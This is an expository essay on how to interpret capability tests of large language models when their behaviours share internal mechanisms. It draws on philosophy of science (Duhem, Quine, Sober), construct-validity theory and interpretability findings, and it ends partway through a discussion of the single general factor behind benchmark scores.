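# Testing one capability of a large neural network when its behaviours share internal mechanisms

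## Capability claims, tests and shared components

A capability test measures what an AI model can do by giving it tasks of one kind, such as sums or translations, and counting the right answers. Large language models (neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) need such tests because nobody programs their abilities in by hand. Most tests cover one ability at a time, but abilities share parts of the network. The parts that help with a sum in Spanish may also help with a Spanish recipe, or with a column of figures in an English table. A score can therefore rise or fall because of a part that many abilities share, and a tester cannot detect this from that score alone.

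A model might, for example, complete "44 + 22 =" correctly but fail on "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a", the same sum in Spanish words. This pattern is common. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 such problems to thirteen open models, and median accuracy fell from 87.4% in numerals to 17.9% in Spanish.

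This model appears able to add when tested with numerals, but not when tested in Spanish. The failure in Spanish has several possible causes, and the grader records a zero for all of them. The network may never connect "veintidós" with 22, or it may make the connection but fail to pass the result to whatever part of the network does the adding. It may also arrive at 66 but write the answer in a form that the grader rejects, or continue the text without giving an answer.

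### Scores, capabilities and claims

A score is the number of right answers a model gives on one occasion, to particular items with particular wording and settings. A capability is a property of the model that persists beyond that occasion. A capability claim is a statement about such a property, for instance that the model can add two-digit numbers. An isolated test is a test of one capability claim that the tester interprets from behaviour alone, without results from tests of other capabilities or evidence about the network's internal mechanisms.

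In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe the choices a tester makes to turn a capability claim into a score. The tester first decides what counts as doing the task by choosing a set of queries and a condition for success. For two-digit addition, a query is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the model succeeds if it outputs x + y. The tester also needs a prompting strategy, a rule that turns a query such as (44, 22) into text such as "What is 44 + 22?" Harding and Sharadin count the prompting strategy, the software that splits text into tokens, and the rule for picking each next word as background conditions of the test, and they identify the model with the mathematical function that its parameters compute. A benchmark fixes one set of queries and one way of scoring them.

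On this account, the numeral prompt and the Spanish prompt contain the same query under different background conditions. Background conditions can cause a failure even when the ability is intact. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may well get them wrong in a badly lit room. The opposite error is also possible. If Kevin has seen all the test vases before and memorised their labels, he will score perfectly, but his score will be no evidence that he can spot a forgery.

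### What "trying" means for a network

Their own analysis adds a condition to the usual idea of reliable success. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More precisely, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.

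The word "trying" is shorthand for that explanation clause. Harding and Sharadin do not require the network to have intentions, and they offer a test that uses only inputs and outputs. An output counts as directed at addition if it changes when the tester changes something that affects the sum, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" The answer should change if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not if the tester rewords the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34".

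A model can answer 23 + 34 correctly without showing that it can add. If the prompt first tells it to output 57 whatever the question, it gets the sum right, but it still answers 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so it was not adding. If the prompt instead tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may answer 57 by luck, but a harmless rewording is likely to change the answer.

The two checks are coarse. A model that subtracted one number from the other would pass both, since its answers would also depend on the numbers and not the phrasing. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different answers. This is easy for subtraction, because swapping the two numbers changes the sign of a difference but leaves a sum the same. It is harder when the rival explanation is memory of similar problems, because it's unclear how much a question must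 be reworded before it falls outside what the model has memorised.

To apply the same procedure to the Spanish sum, a tester changes "veintidós" to "veintitrés" to see whether the wrong answer changes, then rephrases the question to see whether the answer stays the same. If the output depends on the numbers, the model attempted the sum and failed. Otherwise it made no attempt, and Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol discards the item instead of counting it as a failure. Neither result refutes the general claim that the model can add. Their definition requires only that attempts reliably succeed under *some* background conditions, and presenting sums in numerals may meet that requirement, provided that the model gets many unfamiliar sums right and passes the checks. The Spanish failure counts against the narrower claim that the model can add numbers given in Spanish words. That claim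 may be the one to test for a company that takes orders by text message in Spanish. Harding and Sharadin allow for this because they judge which changes to the input are fair by what the model will encounter in use. Translating the question is therefore a fair change for some claims and an irrelevant one for others.

One drawback of the definition is that "some background conditions" makes a negative verdict hard to justify, since another prompt might always have worked. Discarding non-attempts is also risky, because a tester who discards most of the items judges the model on the few that remain. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in that case. They also consider a hypothetical model trained so effectively that it never attempts hate speech under any prompt. The statement "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of this model, yet most people would want to say that it had lost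 the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, which for a text generator means that the model has some real probability of producing it.

Behavioural tests also cannot distinguish two activities that give the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that one may have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

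### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through the stack as a communication channel, which they call the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. So at any depth, the vector is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

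Layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and neurons, which sit in blocks between the attention heads and process the information at a single token. In "44 + 22 =", the network has to produce the answer at the equals sign, so attention heads must first bring information about both numbers there for neurons to combine. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next token.

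This design makes it likely that different behaviours share components. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there for every later layer unless another part removes it, so a result computed for one task is available to others. The stream also has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that a single block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Individual neurons also typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, probably in part because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with "features", patterns of activity that often match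 a recognisable concept, which they extracted from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A circuit is the set of components that researchers find causally responsible for a model's behaviour on a task. Which components it includes depends partly on the cutoff researchers choose. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) defined circuits using the most important 2.5% of connections and, separately, the top 5%. Ablation means disabling a component, or replacing its activity, to see which behaviours suffer. Steering means adding a vector to the network's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers injected the pattern for "green" just before the model wrote the second line of a couplet,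 and the line ended in "green" instead of the rhyme. A shared component is one that two or more behaviours causally depend on.

### Three places where behaviours share components

Some shared components help the model read its input. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found features in the first few layers that indicate the prompt's language. When they replaced one language's features with another's, the model answered the same question in the other language. An arithmetic question and a history question in French both depend on features of this kind, so a fault in them could lower the scores on two otherwise unrelated tests.

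A model can read a sum correctly and still calculate it wrongly, and a tester can check the two abilities separately. Kisako and colleagues had five models convert arithmetic expressions from English number words into symbols. All five scored 100%, but the same models correctly answered only 41% to 85% of sums written in number words. The grading covered only the first token of each answer, so the perfect scores mostly show that the models can read the first number. Still, they make it less likely that the models failed at the sums because they could not read number words.

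Behaviours can also share the central computation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active on "36 + 59", on a table of astronomical observations where the model has to predict the minute at which a measurement ends, and on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where 1959 plus 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A test of bibliographic knowledge would therefore also have measured some arithmetic, even if its designers did not intend it to.

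Several languages share much of this middle stage. The features for smallness and oppositeness were largely the same in all three versions of the "small" question, and Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If addition works the same way, a larger model is more likely to process a sum written out in Spanish with the same components it uses for numerals.

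The remaining place is the decision about whether and how to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When Lindsey and colleagues increased the activity of the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport more or less at random. These features affect answers to questions on any subject, so a change in them could change a quiz score without changing what the model knows. The open models in the Spanish case had no such training in when to decline, and for them the decision is only whether to continue the prompt with a number, and in what form.

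These examples show that behaviours do share mechanisms, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. They come from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The account of refusal is also incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

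### Four conclusions from one test

People draw at least four conclusions from a test score, often in the same sentence. They may conclude that the model has the capability (*presence*), that it lacks the capability (*absence*), that the score reflects this capability and not a shared one (*specificity*), or that the result will hold in other formats or after somebody changes the model (*transfer*). A score can support one of these conclusions without supporting another.

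The claim that a model has a capability is often the easiest to support. If a model gets hundreds of unfamiliar sums right in numerals, and its answers depend on the numbers rather than the phrasing, then it can add, even if it fails sums written in Spanish. The claim that a model lacks a capability needs much more evidence, because a model can fail for other reasons. The tester has to rule out problems with the auxiliary conditions, meaning everything besides adding that has to go right for the model to pass. Failure in one format is not enough. A tester would want failures in numerals and in words, with and without worked examples, and perhaps after a little extra training, known as fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin note that if a small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the model already had it.

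Specificity can fail even when presence holds. Suppose two models score 80% and 20% on the Spanish test. The higher-scoring model can add, since it could hardly get four in five unfamiliar sums right otherwise. But the two may be equally good at addition and differ only in their Spanish, in which case ranking them by this test would rank their language ability, not their arithmetic.

Transfer fails for 44 + 22, where a sound verdict on numerals does not carry over to Spanish words. It can also fail over time. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so a score from before the fine-tuning is, strictly, evidence about a different system. Transfer can also hold where presence fails. A model instructed to output 57 will get 23 + 34 right in numerals, in Spanish, and under any wording of the question.

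## Philosophical arguments about testing one claim alone

A tester who sees a model fail the Spanish sum knows that something went wrong, but not what. Physicists have the same problem when an experiment contradicts a theory, and philosophers of science have argued about it for more than a century.

### Duhem's argument

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made the classic argument in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1904–5). Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, starts with a simpler case for comparison, in which a hypothesis implies an observation, the observation does not occur, and so the hypothesis is false. Gillies thinks some laws of physics can be refuted in this way. For example, according to Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, so a long run of observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute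 it.

Newton's theory does not meet observation so directly. It consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity, and these imply nothing observable about the solar system until astronomers add auxiliary hypotheses, for example that only gravity acts on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than any of them. Call the four laws T1 to T4, the additions A, and the predicted observation O. The reasoning then runs as follows:

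1. If T1, T2, T3, T4 and A are all true, then O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. So T1, T2, T3, T4 and A are not all true.

At least one member of the group is false, but logic does not pick out which.

Gillies illustrates this with two similar anomalies that had opposite solutions. Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, so Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and changed an auxiliary hypothesis, the number of planets. In 1846 observers found Neptune within 52 arcminutes of the predicted position. Mercury's closest point to the Sun was also advancing about 41 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicted, and Le Verrier again proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. Einstein's general theory of relativity later gave an advance of 42.89 arcseconds, within the error of the measured 41.24 ± 2.09, so this time the problem was Newton's theory.

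The Spanish sum has the same structure. "The model can add" implies that the model will answer 66 only if the auxiliary conditions also hold, from reading "veintidós" to writing the answer in an accepted form. A score of zero shows only that the claim or at least one of these conditions is false.

According to Cabot (2021), *Le holisme de Duhem contre la thèse de Duhem-Quine*, Duhem holds that physicists need auxiliary hypotheses both to derive a consequence from a general law and to connect that consequence with something they can see. A thermometer column standing between the marks for 19.5 and 20 is evidence about the temperature of the water only for someone who accepts certain laws about how thermometers behave. A capability test similarly depends on assumptions about its grader. If the grader accepts only the digits "66", it will mark "sesenta y seis" wrong even if the model adds well.

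Duhem concluded that no experiment can, by logic alone, decide between two theories that both need auxiliary hypotheses. Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, whereas the particle theory of light predicted the opposite. A defender of the particle theory could still have changed an auxiliary hypothesis. The physicist Biot had defended the theory in that way for years, but he gave up after Foucault's result. Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of "good sense", his name for the judgement that guides scientists when logic cannot settle a question. A tester who dismisses a Spanish failure as a formatting problem relies on the same kind of judgement, and Duhem gives no rule for checking it.

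### Quine's wider version

The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from groups of physical hypotheses to a person's beliefs as a whole. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere (quoted in Sober, 2004, *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*). To choose among the possible changes, he recommended "minimum mutilation", that is, making the smallest revision that restores agreement with observation and counting a change to a central belief as larger than a change to a peripheral one. As Sober reads him, Quine held that the evidence alone never shows which belief to give up, so one has to choose by simplicity and conservatism.

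Cabot argues that Duhem and Quine disagree on an essential point, although philosophers often speak of a single "Duhem-Quine thesis". Quine's version leaves no scientific hypothesis open to refutation. On Duhem's version, experiments can overturn even the principles furthest from observation, because these fall with the system they support. Gillies also places Duhem close to those who think experiments can refute theories. Duhem's example was the principle that light travels in straight lines, which people accepted for thousands of years until physicists modified it to explain diffraction.

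Quine's version would allow endless excuses for capability claims. After each failure, a defender of "this model can add" could blame something else, such as the prompt, the software that splits text into tokens, or the sampling rule. Harding and Sharadin's definition already leaves some room for this, since it requires success only under *some* background conditions. Duhem would say that the excuses eventually become unreasonable. Philosophers who replied to Quine try to show that evidence can sometimes establish this without an appeal to good sense.

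### Evidence that bears unequally on its targets

Sober argues against the claim that evidence about a conjunction of a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption can never affect one of them differently from the other. A single counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and Sober's is a medical test. Two companies, one in Madison and one in Middleton, have each tried a tuberculosis kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. A patient called Newman tests positive, and nobody knows which kit the clinic used.

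| Probability of a positive result | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 997/1000 | 990/1000 |
| Newman does not have it | 2/1000 | 5/1000 |

Sober compares likelihoods, meaning how probable each possibility makes the result. If the kit came from Madison, the positive result favours disease over health by 997 to 2. If it came from Middleton, the ratio is 990 to 5. With either kit, the result is overwhelming evidence for the hypothesis that Newman is ill, but it is almost no evidence about the auxiliary assumption of where the kit came from. It favours Madison by 997 to 990 if Newman is ill, and Middleton by 5 to 2 if he is well.

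The example depends on calibration. The companies knew who was ill before they tested anyone, just as Galileo checked his telescope on ships' flags and distant inscriptions before he pointed it at Jupiter. Capability testers rarely have models already known to be able or unable to add, so they cannot build such a table from past results.

Sober also accepts that Quine's picture is sometimes right. Suppose that I seem to see a printed page. Perhaps there is a page and my senses work, or perhaps there is a salami and a demon makes salamis look like pages. Both combinations make the experience equally likely, so the experience is not evidence for one over the other. A model's failure on a sum written in Spanish raises a similar problem. Failure is equally likely whether the model cannot add, cannot read Spanish, or both, so testing it on more Spanish sums would not show which ability is missing.

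### Background theories as instruments

Duhem treated auxiliaries as premises, so that a test with a false auxiliary is an unsound argument. In another reply to Duhem, *How to do things with theory*, Dethier argues that scientists mostly use background theories as instruments rather than as premises, and that instruments should be judged by whether they do their job reliably.

One of his cases is the test of Newton's universal gravity against Huygens's rival theory. The two theories implied different shapes for the Earth, and so different patterns of gravity across its surface. Experimenters measured gravity with pendulums, using the formula *a* = 4π²*l*/*T*², where *a* is the acceleration, *l* the length of the string and *T* the time of a full swing. The formula is false because it ignores the width of the swing, but the error is negligible for small swings, so Huygens told his experimenters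 to keep them small. The test could support universal gravity even though one of its "premises" was false.

Dethier's other case comes from genetics. To find out whether carrying two different versions of a gene gives an advantage, biologists calculate what the next generation would look like without selection. If the two versions have frequencies *p* and *q*, a fraction 2*pq* of the next generation should carry one of each. This model assumes an infinite population and no selection, so it must be false wherever the advantage exists. Biologists use it as a control and treat the difference between its predictions and the real population as evidence of the advantage.

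On this view, an addition test can be worth running even if the claim "the model reads Spanish number words" has exceptions. For example, the model could misread the words for millions without affecting a test that uses only numbers below a hundred. A flawed instrument can also be useful if its flaw is known, because its results can be corrected. Dethier mentions a thermometer that always reads 20°F too high. Scores from a grader that rejects a known share of correct answers could be corrected in the same way.

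In Dethier's account, tests still depend on auxiliaries. Instruments rely on one another, and in some tests scientists can only judge a large group of them together. But how far scientists can separate the instruments varies from case to case. Dethier says they can do this by using the same instrument for the same job in another setting, or by doing the job with a different instrument. For the Spanish sum, a tester could give the model another task that requires reading Spanish numbers, or present the sum in numerals.

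### A failed sum in figures

A calculation with invented figures shows how useful such a check is. Let H be the claim that the model can add, and A the auxiliary assumption that it reads Spanish number words. Before any test, the tester gives H a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.8, and treats them as independent. The model passes the Spanish addition test with probability 0.9 if both hold and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the model fails the test.

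| Case | Probability before the test | Probability of failing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds and reads Spanish | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Adds, does not read Spanish | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Reads Spanish, does not add | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.58 |

Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a claim as its share of the products:

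P(H | fail) = (0.04 + 0.09) / 0.58 = 0.22

P(A | fail) = (0.04 + 0.36) / 0.58 = 0.69

The failure cut the probability that the model can add by more than half, but lowered the probability that it reads Spanish only from 0.80 to 0.69. This difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities, although it resembles the unequal effect that Sober was after. The column of failure probabilities is symmetric in H and A, so if the tester had begun with 0.8 for adding and 0.5 for reading Spanish, the two results would have been swapped. Sober makes this complaint about Bayesian solutions in general. If the starting probabilities are only somebody's opinions, he argues, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to blame one claim more than the other.

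A pass would have been stronger evidence for the ability to add than a failure is against it. A model that cannot add rarely passes, but one that can add may fail because its Spanish is poor. By the same arithmetic, the probability of H after a pass is 0.37/0.42, or 0.88. A pass multiplies the odds that the model can add by 7.4, whereas a failure divides them by about 3.5.

Now add a companion test, in which the model must put numbers in order of size. The numbers are again in Spanish words, so the test depends on the same auxiliary A. The tester gives the ordering ability a probability of 0.5, independent of the rest, and the pass probabilities are as before. If the model reads Spanish, it fails the ordering test with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. If it doesn't, it fails with probability 0.9. Multiplying the earlier products by these figures gives:

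| Case | After failing addition | Also fails ordering | Passes ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds and reads Spanish | 0.04 | × 0.5 = 0.020 | × 0.5 = 0.020 |
| Adds, does not read Spanish | 0.09 | × 0.9 = 0.081 | × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Reads Spanish, does not add | 0.36 | × 0.5 = 0.180 | × 0.5 = 0.180 |
| Neither | 0.09 | × 0.9 = 0.081 | × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.362 | 0.218 |
| P(H), the model can add | 0.22 | 0.101/0.362 = **0.28** | 0.029/0.218 = **0.13** |
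| P(A), it reads Spanish | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

If the model also fails the ordering test, the probability that it can add rises from 0.22 to 0.28, because poor Spanish becomes a more likely explanation for the first failure and inability to add a less likely one. If the model passes the ordering test, it probably reads Spanish, so poor Spanish is less likely to explain the first failure, and the probability that it can add drops to 0.13.

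On its own, the ordering test would have told the tester nothing about addition. It helps because it bears on the auxiliary that both tests use, and so makes the failed addition test more informative. Dethier gives a formula that makes this visible. It averages what the result would mean if the instrument worked and what it would mean if it didn't. If the model certainly reads Spanish, failing the addition test leaves H at 0.10. If it certainly doesn't, the failure is uninformative and H stays at 0.50. Weighting these by the updated probability of A gives 0.69 × 0.10 + 0.31 × 0.50 = 0.22 after the first failure, and the same sum with 0.55 or 0.92 in place of 0.69 gives 0.28 or 0.13. (Dethier writes the formula with the instrument's reliability as it stood before the test. That would give 0.18 here, which is too low, because the failure itself is evidence about the model's Spanish.)

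### Needing auxiliaries and sharing causes

Every test needs auxiliary assumptions. This would be true even of tests on a language model built from modules with nothing in common, because grading its answers would still require assumptions. Duhem and Quine offer no support for the separate claim that a particular model's behaviours share causes. That is an empirical claim about a network, and it can be true of some pairs of behaviours and false of others.

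A second test is less informative about the first result when the two tests share less of the model's mechanism. Suppose that, in the worked example, the model reads number words in sums with one mechanism and in ordering tasks with another, and that the two work or fail independently. Both tests still need an auxiliary assumption about reading, but the probability that the model can add now stays at 0.22 whether it passes or fails the ordering test. If the tester thinks it equally likely that the model has one shared reading mechanism or two separate ones, failing the ordering test too raises the probability to 0.25, and passing it lowers the probability to 0.18.

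Shared causes therefore make a single score harder to interpret, but they also let testers use one test to check another. To do this, testers need to know what the tests share. The calculation assumed that addition and ordering share only the reading of Spanish. If both also depended on an internal representation of number size, a failed ordering test could be evidence against the network's ability to add, rather than a reason to blame a failed addition test on its reading of Spanish.

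All science rests on assumptions, but pointing this out doesn't answer a worry about shared components. We can accept it and still not know whether this model's arithmetic score depends on its Spanish.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists face a version of this problem because nobody can observe reasoning ability or memory directly. They call such an ability or trait a "construct", and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of construct validity, which differ in what a tester must do when a model has shared components.

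Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a set of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things. A test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as expected. For addition, a tester might expect scores on sums written in Spanish to correlate strongly with scores on sums in numerals, and only weakly with scores on questions about Spanish recipes. Shared components are not a problem in themselves, because a nomological network can include them. The tester has to state in advance which relations should come from the shared arithmetic and which from the shared language, then check both, including whether scores for different abilities are suitably distinct (discriminant validity).

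Samuel Messick proposed, and Michael Kane refined, an account in which validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score. The tester states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions needed to reach it from the score, and gives evidence for each. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt this account to machine learning and express it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores of a set of models, together with the assumptions, imply the inference. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the tester narrows the inference.

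Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models scored 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore trust ImageNet more for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will be right elsewhere. Relying on rankings may not work when capabilities share components, since a test of addition in Spanish may rank models by their Spanish rather than by how well they add.

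Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case resembles a claim that a capability is absent. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only the narrow conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not the broader one that such outcomes are unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families for 12,942 variables, and later interviews with 40 of the families revealed influences that the survey had missed or measured badly.

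The evidence this account requires thus depends on the conclusion. A shop that wants to know whether a model can total orders written in Spanish does not need evidence that separates reading from adding, because the job requires both. Someone would need that evidence to conclude that the model cannot add.

Denny Borsboom's stricter 2004 account requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Shared components are most damaging under this account. If two models differ on the Spanish test only because one reads Spanish better, the test has not measured addition across those models, even if both can add and every expected correlation appears.

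### Freiesleben's case for networks, and an answer

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. He objects that, under Messick's and Kane's accounts, a tester can list every step from a score to its use without saying what "reasoning" means. Kane himself held that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben adds that psychologists can seldom give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same language model, so they can build much richer networks.

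Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. A researcher starts from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism. In this theory, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher builds and validates a benchmark for each narrow task, combines the results into a weighted score, and compares the observed correlations with the predicted ones. A mismatch raises Duhem's problem again, since either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. He also admits that a theory of language models' abilities may end up differing from the human one.

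He argues against Borsboom that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. He considers the reply that researchers can find such attributes by studying a network's internal mechanisms, but finds the results too fragmentary, since they concern narrow things such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Defining a capability as a pattern of behaviour does not help either, because one behaviour does not generally cause another, and the causal account is then reduced to a network of correlations.

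The best answer to him starts with addition, which is on his own list. His objection has force against claims about reasoning or morality, but many capability claims are narrow, and researchers have begun to find causal evidence for some of them. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped one addition feature for another, the year in a citation changed. This is close to the kind of evidence that Borsboom asks for.

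Correlations can also mislead, particularly when capabilities share components. If every test in the network relies on the same component for reading Spanish, scores can rise and fall together as the theory of arithmetic predicts, but because of how well the model reads Spanish. Freiesleben concedes that coherence with the network does not establish causation, though he thinks it gives some justification for using the vocabulary. A company deciding how to fix a model that gets sums wrong has more need to know the cause than to justify the vocabulary.

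This answer is also limited, because one feature in one model is not "the ability to add", and changing an answer by intervention does not show that differences between models' scores come from differences in adding. For now, Borsboom's demand is reasonable for narrow claims about models whose internals researchers can study, and a network of relations is the more practical standard in other cases. The accounts are compatible. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal account as a definition of validity and the argument-based account as a way to establish it.

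### Sound inferences that do not join up

Even a valid measure of a capability may not support the conclusion that people want from it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes four uses of a score: describing how a model did on certain items, measuring a capability, predicting some other outcome, and informing a decision. Each use needs its own evidence. For example, a model's score of 18% on a set of Spanish sums may be a perfect description of its results, a poor measure of addition, and a good predictor of mistakes in Spanish orders.

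Scores on a set of tests can also correlate as theory predicts without predicting behaviour. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The scores correlated with one another as expected, for instance at 0.47 between sexism and racism. But the questionnaires did not rank the models in the same order as their behaviour on matched tasks, and for sexism and racism, models that scored higher on the questionnaire tended to score lower on the task. This is a problem for basing a capability claim on a few expected correlations, although Cronbach and Meehl's account can also require the network of expected relations to include behaviour outside the tests.

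Reynolds's main principle is that two justified inferences do not always make a justified chain, because there can be a gap between them. In one of his invented cases, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. Neither figure covers drafts that leave out an important case. If the product leaves one out on 20% of requests and the lawyers have no procedure for noticing, a fifth of the finished memos are defective, even though both original figures are still true.

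Links can also meet and still fail. Suppose that one study relates a benchmark score B to errors in drafts, D, and another relates those errors to the final result after human review, Z. The prediction that people want is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = *d*, B) × P(D = *d* | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes *d*.

The review study supplies only P(Z | D). Using it in the formula is safe if, once the draft outcome is known, the benchmark score does not help predict the review outcome. A shared component can break that condition. For example, the models with the best Spanish addition scores might score best only because they read Spanish best, so that most of their remaining errors are wrong totals, while weaker models mostly misread words. If a clerk notices misread words easily but rarely checks totals, the clerk's average catch rate would overstate how often the best-scoring models' errors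 are caught.

A direct study of the intended use sometimes makes the chain unnecessary. Reynolds calls this replacement. He imagines a law firm that will accept defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. One defective memo in a sample of 200 gives an upper confidence bound of 2.35%, which supports the use. Two give a bound of 3.11%, which he classes as unresolved, not as a failure. Eighteen defeat the claim. The shop with Spanish orders could likewise test a sample of its own orders, without deciding whether the model can add. The result would hold for that version of the model and that kind of order, and the shop would need new evidence after any material change to either.

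## Correlations between benchmark scores across models

Cronbach and Meehl argued, in their account of validity, that testers find out what a test measures partly by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. Public leaderboards now list enough results to do this for hundreds of language models, and researchers have used them to estimate how many distinct abilities the benchmarks measure. They usually find that models which do well on one benchmark do well on nearly all of them, so a single number captures most of the differences between models' scores. This is a serious problem for the claim that an arithmetic test measures arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence that arithmetic shares components with other abilities inside any one model.

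### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two tests of the same ability should broadly agree on which models are better, and each should agree less with tests of other abilities. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and tabulating all the correlations. For the Spanish sum, the traits could be adding numbers and ordering them, and the methods could be numerals and Spanish words. If scores on Spanish sums correlate more strongly with scores on numeral sums than with scores on Spanish ordering, this supports the claim that the test measures adding. If the reverse is true, the test probably measures Spanish more than adding.

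Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a geography quiz, the correlations give no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability (specificity), even if the models plainly solve mathematical problems (presence).

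Two benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, rank models almost as similarly as two from the same category. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, computed rank correlations, which measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the same models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.)

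### One factor behind every score

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general factor" to explain it. The same idea for language models gives the one-factor model:

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here x_i is a model's score on benchmark i, g is its level on the general factor, and e_i is everything else that affects the score. The loading λ_i is how strongly benchmark i depends on g. If the scores and g have mean 0 and variance 1, and the e terms are unrelated to g and to one another, then g is the only thing two benchmarks have in common, and the correlation between their scores is the product of their loadings, λ_i λ_j.

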